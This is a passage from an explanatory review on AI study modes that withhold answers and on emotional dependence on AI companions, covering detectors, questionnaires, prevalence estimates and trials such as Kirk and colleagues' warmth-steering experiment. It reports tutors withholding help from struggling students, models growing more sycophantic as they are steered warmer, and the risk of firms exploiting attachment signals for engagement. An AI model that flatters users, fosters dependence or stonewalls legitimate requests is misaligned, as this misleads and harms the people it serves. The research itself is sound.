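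Independent tests of the modes have been informal. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper that presents a rival tutoring model, describes dozens of conversations with the 2025 versions of all three. The modes often gave away answers, missed what the student already knew and relied on multiple-choice questions. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a writing teacher deliberately got the exponent wrong when putting 0.000084 into scientific notation, and study mode caught the mistake and explained it. It did worse with an essay: it said it would not write the paper, then supplied a template for the thesis statement and rewrote the teacher's opening paragraph as an "example" that a student could have pasted in.

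The largest test comes from OpenAI, which makes study mode. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that the company randomly assigned more than 300 college students to prepare for exams with study mode or with ordinary web search and YouTube. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but neuroscience scores showed no distinguishable difference. Nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether study mode's questions and hints helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well. OpenAI is now studying effects over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

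### Objections to holding back help

Restrictions may discourage the people who most need to learn. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker students and made them rely on the system more. A conversation from their own study shows how this can happen. A participant asked how to work out (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9, and the assistant explained how to begin the division. The participant tried 1/3, which was wrong, and the assistant said to redo the subtraction, though the mistake may well have been in the division. The participant tried 2/4, got the same hint, and asked for the answer. After a second failed attempt, a tool should change its approach, perhaps by working through a similar problem in full. The feedback on habits looks safer in this respect. Maier and colleagues found no sign that it worked less well for people with low confidence, though such differences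 are hard to detect.

Users can also get around a restriction by opening another chatbot. No tool's design can prevent this, and a strict tutor may lose its users to a more lenient one. This is a good reason to give the full answer when a user explicitly asks for it, because the user then stays and the tool can follow up with a practice problem. Where people must be able to use a skill unassisted, a school or employer needs supervised tests.

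The objection that people prefer direct answers is partly true, and a company that withholds them may lose customers. But not every measure that helps users keep their skills is unpleasant. People who got feedback on their habits reported less mental effort than people who got the points reward, and no more than people who had only the assistant. A designer can also base the defaults on the skills a user wanted to keep when she started, rather than on what she wants in a moment of irritation.

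The objection about lost time is right for experts. If Marcus makes 30 requests a day and spends 40 seconds per request reading hints he doesn't need, he loses 20 minutes a day and learns nothing. The tool should give him direct answers in areas where he is already skilled.

### A specification for one coding assistant

Suppose Leila and Marcus's firm can configure its assistant and wants to protect its staff's ability to notice when a program will charge a customer twice. The settings below apply only to code that handles payments.

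| Choice | Default for Leila | Default for Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the payment library | Given at once | Given at once |
| Handling of dropped connections | Hints first, full code on explicit request | Full code at once |
| Timing | No suggestions until she has written a plan | Suggestions as he types |
| What the user does first | Lists what could fail and what the program should do then | Nothing |
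| Comments on the user's work | One specific correction and one question | Only faults he may have missed |
| Feedback on habits | After each payment task, in two sentences | With his test results |
| Price of the full code | One extra click | None |
| Unassisted test | Two short programs a week, some with planted faults | Four programs every three months |
| Urgent repairs to a live system | Full code at once | Full code at once |

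The assistant helps Leila in three stages, giving less help at each one. In the first, before she writes her plan, it shows her a worked example from a different program, such as the theatre booking system that reserves two seats. In the second it gives only hints, and in the third it only comments on her finished plan. She moves up a stage when she judges four test programs in a row correctly, including at least two with faults, and moves back a stage after two wrong judgments in a row. Some of the test programs must have no faults, or she could pass by calling every program faulty.

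After a task, the user might see this message: "You planned for a declined card, but the assistant planned for the dropped connection, so you haven't practised that part yet." If she asks for the full code, the assistant provides it and offers her a similar problem the next day.

Marcus's tests are meant to detect whether his skills are fading from disuse. If he starts missing faults he used to find, he reviews some code each week before seeing the assistant's comments. If the firm moves its payments to a language he doesn't know, he gets Leila's settings for that language until he passes the same tests.

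The weekly tests, the run of four and the three stages are untested starting points. With enough trainees, the firm could run a three-month withdrawal trial comparing those who used these settings with those who used the ordinary assistant. If both groups did equally well, the firm could drop the extra steps and save Leila time.

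## Recognising emotional dependence on a companion

Leila's firm can test whether she still notices double charges by giving her a program that contains one. Emotional dependence has no equivalent test, so an observer has to look for signs of it.

### Strong and weak signs

The table lists the signs from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgment based on the definition of emotional dependence, because researchers have not yet established which signs best predict later harm.

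| Sign | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to stop or cut down | A student deletes the app every Sunday, reinstalls it by Tuesday and keeps missing morning lectures | She also needs the chatbot for practical help, such as translation |
| The AI as the only source of comfort | After bad news, a man can't calm down until he has talked to it | He has nobody else to turn to |
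| Withdrawal from people | A teenager turns down invitations so that he can talk to it | Depression or bullying that began earlier |
| Deference on important decisions | A woman leaves her partner because the chatbot advised it | She also asked friends and had her own reasons |
| Lasting distress when access is lost | Weeks after an update changed the companion, its user still sleeps badly and misses work | Ordinary grief, or the loss of practical help |
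| Long hours of use (weak) | Two hours every evening | Enjoyment, or a quiet period in someone's life |
| Affection (weak) | A pet name, or "I love you" | Fondness that costs the person nothing |
| Self-disclosure (weak) | Telling it about a divorce | A wish to think aloud |

Failed attempts to stop come first among the strong signs because the person has decided for herself how much chatbot use is too much. Distress at losing access comes last because attachment alone can cause it. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, writes that grief after losing a valued companion may be understandable, but becomes more worrying when it lasts or disrupts daily life.

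Confiding in a chatbot is too common to be much evidence of emotional dependence. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

Hours of use can overstate or understate emotional dependence. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He talked to them for about two hours a day, which many people spend watching television, but he was sleeping badly, his work was suffering and he could not stop thinking about the idol. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers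 with two sisterly characters and ruled out romantic themes. Over the next ten days he gradually improved while still using the chatbot, though a single case can't show that the change of characters helped.

Lakhan suggests separately assessing how strong the attachment is, how flexibly the person can adjust their use, and how the use affects their life. A widower who talks to a companion every evening may be strongly attached to it but have no trouble adjusting his use and suffer no harm from it. If he skips an evening when his daughter visits and sleeps well afterwards, his fondness for the companion is no cause for concern.

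### What different observers can see

Users are in the best position to notice their own failed attempts to stop. Someone who is unsure whether she can stop can choose something she wants to do at the time she usually talks to the companion, such as choir practice, and see whether she goes. One missed practice means little, but if she keeps missing them and this bothers her, that is good evidence that she has lost some control.

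A parent can notice changes in sleep, schoolwork and friendships without reading any messages. The most useful question to ask a teenager is probably what the chatbot gives him that other people don't. If he says it is the only one who doesn't laugh at him, the parent has learned about a problem at school that taking away the phone would not solve.

Clinicians can ask whether a patient withdrew from other people before she began using the companion. If she stopped seeing friends a year before she downloaded the app, the companion did not start her withdrawal, though it may be prolonging it. Clinicians can also ask whether another assistant with the same abilities would do just as well. Lakhan distinguishes reliance on a particular companion from practical reliance on what AI can do, such as helping a disabled person to write. An outage could badly disrupt someone who relies on that help,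 even if they have no emotional bond with the AI.

Suicidal thoughts, mania, severe depression and losing touch with reality are urgent whether or not the person is dependent on a companion, and they all need established professional assessment and treatment.

Unlike a parent, a product team has the user's conversations and the times of each visit, but it knows about the user's friends, sleep and work only if the user mentions them.

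### Fourteen behaviours in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much can be learned about emotional dependence from users' conversations. From 44 earlier studies, they listed 14 behaviours that may indicate dependence, then looked for them in conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika, a companion app, had donated for research. After removing 41 conversations that consisted only of role-played stories, they had 114 from 110 people. Three to five readers labelled each message, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported.

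At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%). The table's last column shows how well the best automated detector for each behaviour performed.

| What the user does | Times found | Conversations | Best detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confides personal matters | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its advice on personal matters | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
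| Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge their feelings or important decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Gets upset when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Picks up emotions from its words or tone | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it, or fears that it will change | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
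| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Says it fills a gap in human company | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Says they have less need of other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 63.2% consists largely of weak signs, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Confiding in the AI and treating it as a companion account for 62% of everything the readers found. Strong signs were much rarer. Users relied on the AI for comfort in 16 of the 114 conversations and let it judge their feelings or decisions in 13, and only one user described trying to stop and failing.

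Most of the instances also came from a few relationships. Of 12,726 user messages, 1,243 (9.8%) showed at least one of the behaviours. Five conversations contained 61% of those 1,243 messages, and two contained 43%. A typical conversation with any of the behaviours had four such messages, so an overall average would describe few users accurately.

The readers found observable harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. They counted a harm only if it was linked to the AI, so a user's grief over a job loss did not count. The most common harms were negative emotions, in eight conversations, and dependency, in six. There was one case of displacement and one divorce.

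Some of the harms in the 12 conversations were probably minor. In one short conversation, a user and a new chatbot "friend" did not share a sense of humour. Other harms were more serious, and several conversations mixed harm with benefit. One woman told her companion that it had helped keep her alive, and it encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she also felt guilty for not spending more time with it and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back.

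Harm often accompanied the 14 behaviours, partly because the definitions overlap. One of the behaviours is relying on the AI for comfort, and one of the harms is dependency, which includes relying on it for emotional support, so a single message could easily count as both. The two labels appeared together 11 times, more often than that behaviour appeared with any other harm.

The conversations also give little idea of how reliance develops, because only 63 people's records had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less. The donors were English-speaking adults who were willing to share their conversations, so teenagers are missing, and people who are ashamed of their use may be too.

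### Where automated detection fails

Nguyen and colleagues built the detectors from three openly available language models, which they ran on their own computers to protect the donors' privacy. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that finds 90% of cases and is right in 80% of its alarms has an F1 score of 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.85. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector met the researchers' standard, which required an F1 of at least 0.70 and good performance on messages without the behaviour. The table may overstate the detectors' performance, because it gives the best result from many combinations of model and instructions, all scored on the same conversations. The perfect score for filling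 a gap in human company is based on seven messages from four conversations.

None of the detectors identified any user who returned despite trying to stop or who had less need of other people. There were only six examples of these two signs, so chance may partly explain the misses. But the problem is likely to persist, because someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it may never tell the chatbot, and someone who has stopped phoning his sister may not mention her. These are among the strongest signs of dependence, so a company that monitors only conversation text will tend to miss the users it should worry about most. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding records of use over time and users' own reports.

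### What the questionnaires measure

Questionnaires can cover things that a conversation leaves out. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a five-item scale on 5,855 people and found that it measured the same thing in both sexes and at different stages of school. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed the AI Attachment Scale in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI* describes a scale from Waseda University in Japan that measures bonds with AI using a theory of how people bond with each other. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fourth scale, LLM-D12, covers both practical and emotional dependence.

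| Scale | What it measures | What a high score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five-item scale (Wei and colleagues) | Emotional dependence on chatbots, apart from task use and time spent | Closest to emotional dependence |
| AI Attachment Scale (Kasturiratna and Hartanto) | Emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for AI | A strong bond, which may be harmless |
| LLM-D12 | Reliance on AI for tasks, and reliance on it as a relationship | Depends on which part is high |
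| Waseda scale | Anxiety (needing reassurance from AI) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness to it) | High anxiety may go with dependence, while high avoidance points the other way |

None of these scales has a published cut-off score for identifying who is dependent. Lakhan says that the AI Attachment Scale has no diagnostic threshold, and the published summaries of the other three don't give one. To validate a cut-off, researchers would have to compare people's scores with an independent assessment, such as a clinical interview, and find the score that best separates those with a problem from those without.

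People who scored higher on the AI Attachment Scale tended to be more socially anxious, but they also reported more positive feelings and greater life satisfaction. Lakhan notes that loneliness was associated with using AI in place of human contact, but not with overall attachment. Someone using the scale to look for dependence should therefore pay most attention to the answers about replacing human contact.

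A questionnaire without a cut-off score is probably best used to compare one person's answers over time. A counsellor could give a student the five-item scale in October and again in January, then ask about any answer that had changed a lot, since a small change may be due to chance.

### Whether to call it an addiction

Many of the other questionnaires borrow their questions from research on addiction. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that any behavioural addiction has six components:

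- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- mood modification, when they use it to change how they feel
- tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal, when they feel bad without it
- conflict, when it damages relationships or responsibilities
- relapse, when they return to it after trying to stop

Karen Shen and colleagues compared 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots, or feared they might be, with six components of behavioural addiction (UBC Science, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). Their use fell into three main patterns: role play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless questions and answers. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, many said that the chatbot dominated their thoughts, and others had tried to quit and failed. Nguyen and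 colleagues cite research that documents tolerance, withdrawal and relapse alongside lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork.

Shen and her colleagues think this makes a strong case that AI addiction exists. But they chose posts by people who already thought in terms of addiction, so the study can show that such experiences exist but not how common they are or whether they amount to a disorder. The two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, list gambling disorder, and ICD-11 also lists gaming disorder, but neither lists a disorder of chatbot use.

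Vasiliu points out that the questionnaires can lead to circular reasoning. Researchers take statements from questionnaires about smartphone or social media addiction, replace "smartphone" with "AI", and conclude from the high scores that AI addiction exists. Anyone who uses a chatbot a lot may agree with some of those statements. Vasiliu also cites critics who see a moral panic about new technology and find no convincing evidence that chatbot use impairs people's control or daily functioning.

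The symptoms can have other explanations too. A user who misses a companion after an update may be in withdrawal, or may be grieving for something that felt like a partner. Heavy use may also be a way of coping with another problem. Vasiliu describes a study of 3,843 Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. If that is typical, treating the depression may do more good than restricting the chatbot. The case for a separate addiction would be much stronger if researchers accounted for such problems and still found that people lost control of their use and suffered as a result.

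Researchers also disagree about whether people are attached to chatbots in the sense that psychologists use for children and parents. According to the HBS AI Institute, Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory already explains these relationships. Lakhan accepts that users may seek contact and comfort from an AI and feel distress at separation, but considers the evidence tentative that an AI serves as a secure base, as a parent does by giving a child the confidence to explore alone. The Waseda team say their results do not show genuine emotional attachment to AI.

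Clinicians and families can act without settling either dispute. Vasiliu suggests looking for four features: loss of control, harm to work, study or social life, reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions, and continued use despite knowing about the harm. These features are provisional and don't define a disorder. Calling someone an addict may suggest that they must give up chatbots altogether, and Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for this problem.

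### How many people are affected

Estimates of dependence range from well under 1% of users to most of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. In the research on Chinese adolescents, 17% counted as dependent at first and 24% a semester later. In a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 33% were classed as having addictive patterns of use.

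These figures measure different things. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) and found that some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others used addiction only for something more severe. Several defined dependence as excessive reliance, including for schoolwork. More than half of the studies used university students, and most surveyed people only once.

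The lowest estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is much closer to emotional dependence than fondness is. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

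That number could be too high or too low. It misses dependent users who don't reveal their dependence in a given week, and it includes some people who aren't dependent. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The figure also covers a general assistant, and the rate could be much higher on an app that people download for company.

### Why most alarms can be false

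When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who don't have it. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of dependent users, and 95% specificity, so it correctly leaves alone 95% of everyone else. These rates are invented. The share of alarms that are right depends on p, the proportion of people who are dependent:

share of alarms that are right = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

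| Dependent users | Out of 100,000 people | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 20,000 | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| One in a hundred | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.15%, as in OpenAI's estimate | 150 | 135 | 4,993 | 3% |

The detector is the same in every row, but as dependent users become rarer, correct alarms fall from 18,000 to 135 while false alarms rise from 4,000 to almost 5,000. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases. Its figure is 0.15% of users, whereas this invented detector would flag about 5%. Unless the company corrected its figure afterwards, its own system must have a far lower false alarm rate.

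Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one in five messages showed the target behaviour. In the full conversations, users let the AI judge their feelings or decisions in only about one in 146 messages. The researchers therefore warn that the test does not show how precise the detectors would be in a real product.

By the same arithmetic, a strong sign is more likely to indicate actual dependence in a clinic than in an app, because people who seek help about their chatbot use are much more likely to be dependent than the average user.

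A second check can make positive results much more reliable. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users are dependent, and everyone the detector flags then answers an equally accurate questionnaire. If the two make mistakes independently, 810 of the dependent users would test positive on both, along with about 248 of the others. About 77% of users who test positive on both would be dependent, compared with 15% of those flagged by the detector alone. However, the process would miss 19% of dependent users instead of 10%.

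In practice, checks for emotional dependence are rarely independent of each other. If a detector wrongly classifies someone's dry humour as despair, it will probably do so again in the next message, so ten alarms about one person may be hardly stronger evidence than one. A questionnaire about sleep, friends and attempts to stop using the companion is a better second check, because its errors have different causes.

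A product team should match its response to the strength of the evidence. When one user in a hundred is dependent, a single alarm is wrong about 85% of the time. These mistakes do little harm if the product only asks what the user thinks before offering advice. But if it locks the account or contacts a parent, it will do so needlessly to more than five users for each dependent user it reaches, and some of those users may lose a source of support. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

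Detecting dependence intrudes on users' privacy even when the company does nothing with the result, because it involves analysing some of the most private conversations people have. Nguyen and colleagues recommend telling users about the monitoring, giving them some control over it and keeping as little data as possible. They also warn that a company could use the same signals to increase engagement. For example, a sales team could target subscription offers at users who can't bear to lose their companion.

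## What sustained companion use does to attachment, loneliness and social life

People often feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. Studies that followed people for a month or a year have not found a clear lasting benefit, and in some of them the heaviest users were worse off. Both findings can be true because the studies measured loneliness at different moments and compared different groups.

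### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues recruited people online and assigned them, largely at random, to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, an AI companion that ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and others chatted with Jessie believing it was a person. The rest chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and afterwards on a 100-point scale.

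| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with the AI, believing it was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to the AI reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another participant. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it helped more than watching YouTube, but this is less certain. Loneliness fell in the YouTube group too, and with only 37 people the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). Doing nothing was a harsh comparison because participants had to sit alone with no phone, company or pet.

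The human partners were strangers from the same crowdworking site, so the experiment can't show how a chatbot compares with a friend, or even with a stranger who writes every week. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that could serve as a benchmark for a longer comparison. Trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and the calls reduced loneliness.

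In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered daily questions about loneliness. The chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after. After talking, they were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that decline.

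Most of each day's relief seems to have worn off by the next day. If every drop of about 6 points had lasted, someone who began the week at 40 would have ended it near zero. Erik Hermann, a marketing scholar quoted by the writer Schoenberger, calls the finding "momentary relief from loneliness".

Feeling heard seems to explain much of the relief. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared Jessie with an assistant that gave no emotional responses and with a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

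Users' reports are also mostly favourable. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika and found that 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned it averaged 4.73 stars, against 3.96 for the rest. But people who felt worse and deleted the app may never have left a review, and lonely people may give higher ratings in general.

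People with few others to talk to may benefit most. A survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found that those who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had little human contact. But the more emotionally dependent users were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. These are correlations, so they can't show that the companions caused the differences.

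### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. The chatbot was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and alter.

The researchers changed how warm the model was by altering its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many layers to produce a reply. From examples of warm and cold replies, Kirk and colleagues worked out a further list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to the activations at one layer:

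new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At +1, the most sociable setting, the model joked, simulated emotion and invented a life for itself. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can often undo them by asking a model to talk like a close friend. In tests, steering held up much better against such requests.

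Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations, though memory made little difference.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking the chatbot separately from wanting more of it. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, a weekly rating of how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. The table compares relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on 100-point scales.

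| Outcome | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
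| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after only |

Over time, people found the warm models less appealing and the cold ones more appealing. Yet people who used the warm models grew sadder about stopping, even though they felt less understood than they had at first. In close human relationships, the excitement also fades, but people usually come to feel better understood.

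Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than wanting the chatbot more each week. The distress was far milder than the grief some users describe when a companion they love shuts down.

Kirk and colleagues checked these self-reports by observing behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9). But the overall goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold models, so many people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

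#### The dose that produced the most attachment

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (+0.5) and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion and claims about an invented life put people off when they are excessive. Designers therefore can't assume that a companion less effusive than the most extreme ones is safer.

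Ordinary chatbots have been moving towards that moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale, and the median 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of +0.28. The analysis doesn't include the models people use now, which may be warmer or colder.

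The model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than people used in the trial. People in the trial may therefore have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them, and a warm chatbot that also disagreed with them might have different effects.

#### No lasting effect on health

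People answered standard questionnaires before and after the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with others). The relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

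These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect of warmth over a month. The trial can't rule out an effect of chatbot use itself, because the people with cold models were also using a chatbot. Some people may also have been helped or harmed even though the average effect was near zero.

People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics (−0.06 standard deviations). To see whether emotional conversations did harm or merely failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had talked to the model in a single session a month earlier. The people who had discussed politics for a month were doing better than the single-session group, and those who had discussed their emotions were doing about the same.

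That comparison is much weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Someone willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from someone who signs up for one session. The result fits the idea that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, but it can't establish this.

People felt better immediately after talking to the models. The relationship-seeking models raised mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the weeks.

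### The 23% who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking diverge. Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's ratings over the month and recorded whether it rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% as showing signs of a dependency forming, but this does not mean that 23% of people became emotionally dependent. Any upward slope in separation distress, however slight, counted as a rise, and distress tended to rise for everyone as the study ended. The 23.0% also includes people who had the cold or unaltered models.

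The effect of the warm models on this pattern is more informative, because the researchers assigned the models at random. They report it as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people, about one more showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with relationship-avoiding ones.

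Among people who discussed emotional topics rather than politics, there was also about one additional person showing the pattern for every 23. When the emotional topics were combined with a relationship-seeking model, there was one for every 11. After a month, roughly 27% of people with that combination would show the pattern, compared with 18% of those who discussed politics with a cold model, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

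The word "harm" in the name comes from medicine and goes beyond what the trial measured. The additional people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but the researchers did not check whether they slept badly, avoided friends or failed to cut down. They also used one-sided tests, which are more lenient than two-sided ones. Following the same people for a year would show whether the pattern leads to dependence or disappears as the novelty wears off.

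### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length on ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The results cover the 981 who finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a form of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a daily conversation topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). At the end, people were on average a little less lonely and also socialised a little less. There was no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

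Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that neither the chatbot's form (text or voice) nor the task had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. Phang and colleagues had reported that voice users did better than text users, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. People chose how long to use it, and the voice versions led them to use it for longer. The adjustment therefore loses the advantage of randomisation, because voice and text users who talked for the same length of time may have been different sorts of people.

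The widely repeated finding that heavy use is associated with loneliness and dependence is based on how much participants chose to use ChatGPT, which the trial did not randomise. Most people used it for little more than the required five minutes, but a few used it far more. By the end, the tenth of participants who used it most, and others with nearly as much use, socialised less and had become more emotionally dependent.

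The researchers adjusted for how participants were at the start, which accounts for some obvious alternative explanations but not for events during the month. A woman whose partner leaves her in the second week may become lonelier, stop going out and talk to ChatGPT every night. Her data would look as if heavy use had made her lonely. The researchers also took the baseline for emotional dependence late, at the end of the first week.

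Phang and colleagues used a language model to look for emotional content in nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most kinds were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted emotional content somewhat differently, but the results most likely differ because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

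Emotional use also varies widely between users. Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of them rarely or never showed any given emotional sign, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. If companion use mainly harms people in this small group, a trial of a thousand ordinary adults who talk for five minutes a day could easily miss the harm.

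### Displacement over a year

Longer studies have followed people who already used companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how large a part the chatbots played in users' lives, how far users turned to them for company, and how much users confided in them.

Heavy users mostly remained heavy users. A year later, people for whom chatbots had played a larger part at the start used them more for company and confided in them more. Habitual use can therefore lead people to use chatbots for company, even if they started using them for something else.

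Zhang and colleagues found no direct association between how much people initially used chatbots and their well-being a year later, after accounting for earlier well-being and current use. The association was indirect, through continued heavy use. People who were still using chatbots heavily at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for much of that association. This is consistent with chatbot use displacing in-person contact.

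An indirect association is the product of the steps that make it up. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being:

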